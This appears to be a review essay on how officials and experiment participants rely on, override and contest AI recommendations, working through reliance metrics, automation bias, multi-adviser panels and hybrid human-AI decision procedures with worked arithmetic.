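# How people act on and contest competing AI recommendations in public decisions

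## Advice, reliance and the ways a recommendation is contested

Public officials increasingly make decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. A recommendation here is any output that a system offers to somebody who has to make a decision, whether a score, a label, a forecast, or an answer with an argument attached. Some systems are formulas that turn a few facts from a person's records into a risk score, a number predicting, say, a missed court date. Others are chatbots, which produce arguments in ordinary prose. All of them act as advisers, while a person or a public body, the decider, still makes the decision and answers for it. Researchers in psychology, computer science, law and public administration study when deciders follow such advice, when they reject it, and whether their decisions get better or worse.

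In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict from a short profile whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The profiles came from real records in Broward County, Florida, and listed eight facts: age, gender, race, three counts of earlier offences, the current charge and its severity. The AI advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a chain of questions about the profile. The trees were equally accurate, each right on 35 of the 50 test cases, but they gave different predictions for some defendants.

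Suppose a judge has to decide whether to release such a defendant, a 24-year-old man with two earlier offences and a new burglary charge. One tree predicts that he will reoffend, and another predicts that he won't. The judge was inclined to release him, but after reading both predictions she detains him.

Reliance means letting a recommendation determine or change one's decision, so the judge relied on the first tree's prediction if it changed her mind. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an adviser. A judge who says she deeply distrusts software may still follow it every week. If the man would in fact have stayed out of trouble, the judge showed overreliance by following a wrong recommendation and underreliance by rejecting a right one. Her departure from the second tree's prediction is an override,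 whether or not it was wise. Contestation is a challenge to a recommendation, or to a decision based on it, by argument, appeal or lawsuit. The man's lawyer could contest the prediction by objecting that it ignores his new job, or contest the decision by appealing against the detention.

When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, any decision follows one and overrides the other. For example, if a court file records two conflicting predictions about a defendant and the judge's decision to detain him, a reader cannot tell whether she relied on either one without knowing what she thought before she saw them. Because she detained him, nobody will learn what he would have done if released.

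### Measuring reliance

Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by using old cases with known outcomes and asking for the decision twice. This set-up is usually called the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is whoever makes the decision, in a courtroom or elsewhere. Psychologists first used it to study advice between people, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Experiments with an AI as the adviser multiplied from around 2020.

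In each trial, the participant studies a case and gives a first answer, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. In Tsuchiya and Baba's version, participants completed 50 cases and rated their confidence before and after the advice. They also had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation had highlighted, which made it harder to skip the advice without reading it.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for four measures that summarise the results. The table below illustrates them with an invented participant who judges 20 cases with one AI adviser.

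| First answer | AI's recommendation | What the participant did | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept the answer | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept the answer | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Switched | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Kept the answer | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Kept the answer | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Switched | Wrong | 1 |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here that is 9 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 out of 20, or 75%. In 12 of those 15 cases the participant already held the same view before the advice arrived, so the 75% does not by itself show heavy reliance.

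The switch fraction leaves out cases in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer. There were 8 disagreements and 3 switches, so the switch fraction is 37.5%. This is a much better guide to the AI's influence, but it doesn't show whether the switches were a good idea.

The remaining two measures deal with that, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits them to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the participant switched to the AI's advice when the participant was wrong and the AI was right. In the table, that happened in 2 of 5 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the participant kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, which happened in 2 of 3 cases, or 67%. *Biased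 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) says both would ideally be 100%, because the person would then follow the AI exactly when it had the better answer.

Describing how a person uses advice takes both RAIR and RSR, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, while someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse. Accuracy is a separate measure. The participant in the table started with 12 right answers out of 20 (60%) and ended with 13 (65%). Always following the AI would have given 14 (70%). A participant who could always tell good advice from bad would have reached 17 (85%), missing only the three cases where person and AI were both wrong.

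Here, the person who accepts every recommendation does better than the one who is selective, which fits awkwardly with the terms researchers use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, reserves the word "appropriate" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying. That seems right as a description of the person's skill, but being selective doesn't guarantee better decisions, because someone who is poor at judging advice can introduce more errors than they correct. In this example, a human check could have raised the result from 70% to 85%, but the participant in the table achieved none of that gain.

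RAIR and RSR also have limitations. They ignore the three cases in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake, which is reasonable because reliance can't be observed when an answer doesn't change. But the advice may still have done harm in those cases. According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, so the advice may have kept a participant from reconsidering. Both measures also treat all mistakes as equal, although a judge would not consider a wrongful detention and a preventable crime equally bad.

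Comparing studies requires some care because they can label the same behavior differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three naming schemes in a table. When a person who was wrong switches to correct advice, the switch is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The term used here is reliance on a right recommendation.

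### What agreement is worth

The judge with two conflicting trees might reasonably ask for a third opinion. How much that helps depends on how often the advisers are right and, at least as much, on whether they make mistakes on the same cases.

Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of the reverse is the same. When they disagree, each is therefore equally likely to be right, and their advice doesn't help the judge choose between them. If her own judgment is right 60% of the time, independently of theirs, it is a better guide in such a case than the two advisers together.

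With three independent advisers of the same quality there are four possibilities:

- all three are right: 0.7³ = 0.343
- exactly two are right: 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441
- exactly one is right: 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189
- none is right: 0.3³ = 0.027

The majority is right in the first two cases, whose probabilities add up to 0.784, so going from one adviser to a vote of three raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. This is error cancellation, which Tsuchiya and Baba put first among the reasons why several opinions can beat one. When one adviser makes a random error, the other two tend not to make it and can outvote that adviser.

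All of the gain comes from unanimous panels. The panel is unanimous with probability 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37, and it is right in 0.343 of that 0.37, or 92.7% of the time. When the panel splits two to one, the majority is right with probability 0.441 / (0.441 + 0.189), which is exactly 70%, the same as a single adviser, because the dissenter cancels out one member of the majority. On these assumptions, a judge who hears that "two out of three systems" predict a new offence has no better evidence than if she had consulted one.

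The calculations so far assume that the advisers err independently. If all three instead make exactly the same errors, they are unanimous in every case and right in 70% of them, so their agreement is no more reliable than one adviser's recommendation. Real panels will usually fall somewhere in between, and agreement quickly becomes less reliable as the advisers share more errors. If the three give one common answer in half of all cases, with the same 70% accuracy, and answer independently in the other half, a unanimous panel is right about 76% of the time, much closer to 70% than to the 92.7% for fully independent advisers. The decider cannot tell from the outputs whether the advisers agreed independently or gave a common answer.

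The trees in the reoffending task share errors because they all learned from the same 500 training cases and used the same eight facts about each defendant. None of those facts concerns work or family, so any given tree will make the same prediction for a defendant who has just found a steady job as for an otherwise identical one who has not. Adding more trees does not fix this, but a different source of information might. A second system built by other people on other records can therefore be more useful than ten further copies of the first, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

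According to the research on human advice that Tsuchiya and Baba review, people given several opinions prefer to pick and choose among them, and they rarely do better than simple averaging would. Experiments with panels of AI advisers test whether people give unanimous advice more weight than it deserves.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Researchers have named several patterns of error in how people use advice from a single adviser. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an AI-enabled aid more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm should be followed. Both definitions depend on what the evidence supports, and a well-supported decision can still turn out badly, so a single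 wrong decision proves neither.

Automation bias comes in two forms: errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. Judge-advisor experiments measure errors of commission but mostly miss errors of omission, because participants always receive a recommendation.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used such an experiment to compare future army officers with civilians. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each partly obscured picture of an aircraft as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wing, the shape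 of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. After their first answer, they received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and were told that this adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The recommendation was randomly correct or incorrect. In some rounds participants received no recommendation.

The researchers limited the main comparison to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against the guide. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Failing to follow correct advice was the more common error in both groups, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians.

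The first pair of figures is more reliable than the second. Its two figures seem to be shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. (With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, and the table for the cadets has 516.) For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates, adjusted for background and practice scores, are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. Both are roughly double the original figures, so the ratio between the groups is about the same.

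The aversion figures are harder to interpret because participants counted as following advice only if they switched answers. The count of people who failed to follow correct advice therefore appears to include everyone who was right from the start. There were probably many such people, since the cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds. RAIR would exclude them because it counts only participants who were initially wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. These figures are not enough to conclude that officers are ten times more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

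It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest military training and West Point's teaching about AI, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians averaged 52% in practice, hardly better than chance, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking somebody else's answer. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model cannot adjust for the three years between the surveys or for whatever leads people to apply to a military academy. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two, which does favour the training explanation.

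Knowledge of AI does not seem to reduce the error steadily. In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn found slight aversion among people with the least experience of AI and overreliance among those with a little, with the bias levelling off among those with the most. A good system can also increase the error, because people who almost never catch a mistake have little reason to keep checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, concluded that people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

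An average over all cases can also hide the fact that a decision-maker follows advice about some people and resists it about others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, use the term "selective adherence" for one version of this, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. They tested for it in survey experiments in the Netherlands, where participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people adhered to the algorithm no more than to the expert. The second, with 904, repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped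 minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's predictions and the expert's.

For the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants. They again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no selective adherence. Shortly before, a scandal over childcare benefits had revealed that Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but a single survey cannot separate the scandal's effect from civil servants' general habits or their caution when a researcher asks about ethnicity.

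The West Point study reports automation bias and these experiments do not, because they tested for different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. The West Point study counted how often people accepted wrong advice from an AI, whatever they would have done with a human adviser. The results agree where they can be compared, since neither the cadets nor the young civilians at West Point switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. People in these samples seem too ready to accept advice from any source. If so, replacing a human expert with an algorithm neither causes nor fixes the problem, and an official's prejudices can still determine which predictions she accepts.

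### Where a recommendation can be challenged

A laboratory experiment on advice ends with the final answer, but in a public institution the decision-maker, the person affected by the decision, and a court or other reviewer can each contest the advice.

The decider is the first person who can contest a recommendation, and can stop a bad one before it does any harm. But deciders may have less freedom to override than they appear to. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes employees who must accept or decline a system's suggestions, often without fully understanding how it works, and who are still responsible for the result. Their managers expect faster decisions than before, and the employees usually had no say in whether the organisation would adopt the system. The studies reviewed in the paper found that some staff worked around such systems wherever they could,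 while others, who had little influence over their work, accepted the outputs without question. Neither group weighs advice case by case, as people are invited to do in the judge-advisor experiment. Some of the best field evidence on how deciders use their freedom to override comes from bail hearings, where judges may overrule a risk score.

The person affected usually gets involved only once there is a decision to object to. The defendant in the opening example has a lawyer and a hearing, and he knows things about himself that no profile contains, but he struggles to find out what he is arguing against. If the file records only that the judge considered his risk too high, he may never learn of his best argument, which is that one program predicted a new offence and another did not.

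A court, an appeal body or an auditor can demand the explanation that the 24-year-old could not get. Adensamer and colleagues build on a definition of accountability as a relationship in which somebody has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, and may face consequences. Explanations are due inside the organisation as well as to outside bodies, and with an AI system several parties may owe one: the official who followed the recommendation, the manager who bought the system and the firm that built it. They also distinguish "retail" bias, the effect of one official's prejudices on the cases they handle, from "wholesale" bias, the effect of applying one automated procedure to everybody. A successful appeal by the 24-year-old would correct only his own detention. If the first decision tree wrongly recommends detention for every young man charged with burglary, the others will stay in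 custody until a reviewer examines the tree itself.

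## Experiments in which several AI advisers agree or disagree

An official who receives several AI recommendations can see whether they agree, and will probably use that to judge how far to trust them. Since 2024 researchers have run a handful of experiments on how people use this information. Most participants were volunteers from crowdsourcing websites, where people do small paid tasks, and their answers had no consequences for anybody. Such experiments are good for comparing two ways of presenting advice, because participants are randomly assigned to see one or the other, but they are a much poorer guide to how often a judge or a caseworker would follow the advice. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets accepted wrong recommendations about half as often as young civilians did, so the rates depend on who is deciding.

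### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, and 260 of them took part in the experiment on panel size. Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions on a single task. Some did the reoffending task described above, while others predicted from census data whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether somebody at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Each participant had one, three or five decision trees as advisers, all right in exactly 70% of cases. The trees' predictions appeared one after another, each with a short explanation that the language model GPT-4o had written from the three features that weighed most in that prediction.

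Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, average accuracy after the advice was 70.6% with one tree and 73.7% with three, a difference of one or two answers in 50 cases. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one tree and 68% with three. In the reoffending task, the only one that resembles a public decision, panel size made no significant difference. Participants with five trees did not do significantly better than participants with one in any task, although the dating result came close to significance (p = 0.064).

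Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that small panels help and that larger ones add nothing. Small panels helped in two of the three tasks. The claim about larger panels is uncertain because each combination of task and panel size had only 26 to 32 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of one answer in 50. It provides no good evidence that five advisers help, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

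Three trees most likely helped because their errors cancel out, which makes the majority of three a better adviser than a single tree. Participants don't seem to have become better at judging the advice. The researchers looked separately at cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of the two answers is right, so choosing between them by coin flip would be correct half the time. In the income task, participants ended up right in 54% of these cases with one tree and 55% with three. In the reoffending task, they were right in 49% with one tree or three.

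Many participants would have done better by copying an adviser. In the dating task, the median participant with one adviser scored six points below that adviser's accuracy, and the median participant with three scored two points below any one of the advisers alone. People tend to distrust algorithms on matters of taste, and Tsuchiya and Baba had expected to see that distrust in this task.

Five trees may have added so little because they make many of the same errors. Panels of five can also split three to two, and participants gained nothing from panels that split this way.

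### What people make of agreement

Tsuchiya and Baba also grouped the cases by how the panel had voted. The table shows how often participants who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| How the panel voted | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser only | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
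| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A unanimous panel of three AI advisers persuaded about twice as many people as a divided one. Much of this difference is reasonable, because unanimous panels are right more often. But participants were also twice as likely to follow wrong advice from a unanimous panel as from a divided one.

| Task | Adopted the majority's right answer, 3–0 | Same, 2–1 | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority, 3–0 | Same, 2–1 |
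|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, participants who had the right answer abandoned it about four times out of five after they saw wrong predictions from three trees.

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people go along with a group because they assume it is more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they do so to avoid the social consequences of standing out. In Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment, participants gave an obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. Software may be unable to exert normative pressure, since a decision tree, for example, cannot disapprove of anyone.

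The evidence that social pressure made participants switch is thin in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. On average, participants rated the pressure they felt at between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, the one with five advisers on reoffending. People who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves switched more often in two groups. Across these 18 correlations, chance alone would produce about one significant result. A further 88 participants saw panels of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. A few people wrote that repeated similar opinions felt pushy, but participants seem mostly to have treated agreement as evidence.

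That is reasonable only if agreement is evidence that the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which it was not. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from the photographs alone, from the technical specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined recommendation, and half of them also saw the two partial ones. The researchers selected the cars so that the combined recommendation was right in exactly 75% of cases whether or not the partial ones agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.

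Participants followed the AI more often when they could see that its two partial recommendations for a car agreed. They accepted right advice in 80.0% of cases, compared with 70.8% for people who saw only the combined recommendation. They also rejected wrong advice less often, in 25.0% of cases instead of 37.5%. Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 percentage points, but only because the AI was right three times out of four. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, seeing the partial recommendations would have made their decisions worse.

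All three recommendations came from one model, so the same mistaken assumption about car prices could affect its analysis of both the photographs and the specifications. An agency would face the same problem if it ran one chatbot on the interview notes and again on the case file, and its staff counted the results as two opinions. The participants were private car buyers who never learned whether they had been right, and officials who work with a system for years might become warier. The experiment does show that people don't discount agreement just because it comes from one source, at least when nobody points this out.

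Agreement between advisers deserves more weight when the question is open-ended, because two wrong answers to "Which element is this?" will often differ, while two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two quiz tournaments that used open-ended questions. Twenty-three experienced players competed in nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates for every round from a pool of 16 systems. Volunteers had built the systems on language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. For each bonus question, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

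With the AIs' help, the teams raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%, well above the 59.4% they would have reached by picking one of the two AIs at random. Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer, compared with 68% on average. When the AIs gave different answers, teams switched only 45% of the time, even when one of the AIs was right.

Agreement also misled teams now and then. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer of their own in more than 10% of cases, against 1.7% overall. (One of the researchers also coded the teams' reasons from video recordings, and by that count every revision that a team justified by the AIs' agreement was right. It is hard to see how both figures can hold, unless the misled teams gave some other reason.)

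The largest failure came when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its AIs had given the same wrong answer. In 64.5% of these cases, the team failed to adopt a right answer from its remaining AI. Overall, teams missed right advice in this way only 3.9% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and found strong teams especially prone to it.

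That label may be a little harsh, because the 64.5% covers only cases in which the shared answer was wrong. When a team and an AI separately reach the same answer to an open question, it is probably right more often than not, so keeping it may be a good habit that sometimes fails. Telling a bias from a good habit would require knowing how often confirmed answers were right, and how often teams kept the right ones.

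Like officials and unlike crowdworkers, the quiz players worked in their own field of expertise, discussed each decision with colleagues and cared about the result. However, the study was observational, and the AIs may have agreed more often on easier questions. An official who has already formed a view and then consults two systems faces a similar temptation if one of them supports her. The tournaments cannot show how much stronger or weaker that temptation would be in an office, where she must justify the decision afterwards.

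### What people make of disagreement

In panels of five AI advisers, a single dissenter made participants less likely to adopt the majority's view. On the reoffending task, participants switched to the majority's answer in 67% of disagreements with a 5–0 majority and 38% of disagreements with a 4–1 majority. On the dating task, they switched in 65% and 42%. The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not statistically significant. Tsuchiya and Baba infer that designers should make minority views visible so that people stop and think.

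Easing conformity is not the same as improving decisions, though, and the results for reoffending show the difference.

| How the panel of five voted | Adopted the majority's right answer | Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority | Final answer right after an initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| 4–1 | 35% | 50% | 37% |
| 3–2 | 22% | 84% | 45% |

The dissenter roughly halved the rate at which people accepted right advice, and there is no sign that it protected them from wrong advice. After an initial disagreement with a 4–1 panel, participants ended up right in 37% of cases, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The figures in the middle column are uncertain, because large majorities are seldom wrong and the spread of the scores suggests that many participants met only one or two such cases. In the income task, a dissenter may have helped,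 since final answers after a disagreement were right in 75% of cases with a dissenter and 56% without one, but that difference was not significant either. Advice from 4–1 panels still raised accuracy over people's first answers in all three tasks, because the majority was usually right and even reluctant switching helped.

Advice from panels that split 3–2 did not raise accuracy in any task. After such advice, average confidence on the 0-to-6 scale fell from 3.79 to 3.17 in the income task and from 3.54 to 3.13 in the reoffending task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, because participants had to reconcile five opinions and five explanations with little reason to prefer one side. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them, but people with five advisers did not rate themselves significantly more confused at the end than people with one. That rating covered all 50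 cases, so it may not reflect confusion over the few with 3–2 splits.

Participants also had less to gain from a 3–2 panel. When advisers are independent and equally good, only the size of the majority's lead matters, so a 3–2 majority is as likely to be right as a 2–1 majority or a lone adviser, and a 4–1 majority is as likely to be right as a 3–0 majority. Yet in every task, participants followed a lone adviser more often than a 2–1 majority, a 2–1 majority more often than a 3–2 majority, and a 3–0 panel more often than a 4–1 panel. They seem to have reacted to the number of dissenters as well as to the lead. The comparison is rough because the trees share errors and probably split on the harder cases, so some of the extra caution may have been justified.

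Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that dissenting second opinions make people reject an AI's good advice along with its bad advice. Their first experiment had 428 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American crowdsourcing site. Each worker decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some workers saw only the AI's recommendation. Others always saw it alongside a second opinion from a worker who had judged the same reviews earlier. The researchers chose earlier workers who had agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time.

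When participants saw a second opinion, they followed the AI's errors less often but also rejected its correct answers more often. Both effects tended to be larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Accuracy did not change significantly. Participants took longer to decide and felt more confident about their correct decisions. A second experiment, with 516 workers, produced similar results whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from a human or from another AI, so the source hardly affected how participants responded.

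Underreliance was almost bound to rise. An earlier worker who agreed with the AI on 30% of the 20 reviews disagreed with it on 14. The AI made only five errors, so at least nine of those 14 disagreements were with correct answers, and the worker could have been right about at most 11 reviews. Part of the harm in that group therefore came from bad second opinions, and a better-informed second adviser might do less harm. Lu and colleagues also observed that second opinions often contradicted the AI where it was right, which gave them the idea of letting people decide when to ask for one.

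In the third experiment, with 336 workers, some participants could request a second opinion at any time. Among everyone with this option, overreliance again fell and underreliance again rose, but decisions no longer took more time. The researchers then compared only the people who had asked at least once with similar participants who never saw a second opinion. In this group, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but tentative, because people who ask for a second opinion differ from those who don't, and comparing them with similar participants may not remove every difference.

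These workers also may not have read the reviews closely. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds. The reviews were nearly 300 words long, which leaves under nine seconds for each, far too little to read one properly. Their behaviour may be informative about overloaded offices where staff rush through files, but it is not very informative about a judge who has read the papers and heard both lawyers. Whether officials would ask for a second opinion when they need one would also depend on things the experiment left out, such as how long an answer takes and whether asking makes them look weak.

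The used-car buyers hardly reacted to disagreement. When the photographs and the specifications pointed to different answers, people who could see the conflict accepted correct advice in 69.4% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 46.7%. For people who could not see it, the figures were 68.8% and 46.2%.

Mishra and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% for cars with and without a conflict, so the conflict did not predict error and participants were right to ignore it. This makes it hard to accept their suggestion that the conflict contained a useful warning that participants failed to use. The argument for such a warning is that even when participants could not see the conflict, they rejected wrong advice somewhat more often on the conflict cars (46.2%) than on the others (37.5%). Perhaps those errors were easier to spot, but there were only eight wrong recommendations of each kind, and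 a few unusual cars could account for the gap.

In other settings disagreement does predict error. For instance, the unanimous tree panels were highly accurate and the divided ones less so. An agency with two systems could test whether this holds for its own work by checking in old cases how often each system was right when they agreed and when they differed. Its staff could then learn how strongly disagreement predicts error, which the used-car participants had no way of knowing.

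With experience, the quiz teams did get better at picking the right AI when the two gave different answers, and their success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. The AIs' confidence scores helped little, since only 52.3% of the revisions teams based on them were right. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped more. According to Gor and colleagues, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when they had such an explanation. The players also found out after each question who had been right. A weather forecaster gets similar feedback within days, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that decision was right.

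### Advisers who differ in their reasons

Advisers can agree on a recommendation but disagree about why it is right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separated agreement on the recommendation from agreement on the reasons in an experiment with 121 people from the United States and Britain. A questionnaire first measured what each participant valued, for example whether they put caring for others above personal achievement. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

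One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. Suppose the participant valued caring above achievement, so her values favoured the party. One adviser told her to go because being there shows that she cares. Another told her to go because keeping her word would strengthen her reputation, a reason based on achievement. The third told her to stay at home because caring for a friend over the long term means not overextending herself.

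Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma. In 40% of choices, they picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the adviser that shared their values and recommended their decision in 31% of choices, and the one that recommended their decision based on values they did not share in 29%. The researchers suggest that people may like to hear an alternative as long as it appeals to something they care about.

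A more ordinary possibility is that some participants agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do, and someone who values caring above achievement may still prefer to stay in and prepare. The participants also never made a decision, so the result concerns whom people would like to consult and is not direct evidence about reliance.

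They then considered new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. No adviser was a clear favourite any more. People also refused to use any of them more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act on the person's behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are the easiest to compare because both covered the same six tasks, while the drafting question used different situations. In the three of those six tasks that affected other people, such as screening job applicants, people refused to let an AI act in 40% of choices, hardly more than the 37% for personal matters such as an apology.

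All of these choices were hypothetical. The quiz teams faced a real version in the buzzer rounds, where an AI teammate could answer on its own and lose points for the team unless the players muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored better by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But Gor and colleagues estimate that 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost the team points. People who say in a questionnaire that they would not let an AI act may still be slow to stop one that is acting.

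The eight dilemmas were private, which limits what they can show about public decisions. A person deciding how to spend her own evening may reasonably prefer an adviser who shares her values, but a benefits officer who chose advisers that way would be letting her own values decide another person's claim. Whose reasons count and who may see them may also differ when a court or appeal body can review the decision.

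### Keeping the human and the AI apart

In nearly all of these experiments people had trouble telling right advice from wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure that doesn't require them to. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and for a yes-or-no decision it works as follows:

1. A person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI assesses the same case separately.
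3. If the two answers match, that answer stands.
4. If they differ, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice, and this decision is final.

Because there are only two possible answers, the second person must agree with either the first person or the AI. The procedure is therefore a majority vote among two people and an AI, in which the second person votes only if the first person and the AI disagree.

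Let *h* be the probability that a person is right and *a* the probability that the AI is right, and assume that all three judge independently. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways, so its accuracy is *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*. If people are right 65% of the time and the AI 70%:

- the first person and the AI are both right: 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455
- the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.127
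- the first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.35 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.159

These add up to 74.1%, better than the people or the AI alone. The first person and the AI differ in 44% of cases, so 100 cases require 144 human decisions.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four datasets came from medicine, three concerned online reviews, two concerned misinformation, and one concerned predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. The researchers formed every possible pair of people who had decided alone, worked out what the tree would have concluded, and compared this with the decisions of people who had received AI advice.

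The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (uncertainty range 3.73 to 5.27). Where the AI also explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, close to guessing, so a second opinion from them could add little.

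The advantage comes from how the two procedures settle disagreements. When people received right advice that contradicted their own view, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person who knew nothing of the dispute sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the advice was wrong, people kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time. The tree is therefore worse at catching the AI's mistakes. It still does better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases across the datasets, so people who kept their own answers often rejected right advice. If people behaved the same way but the AI was right only a little over half the time, the advantage would disappear.

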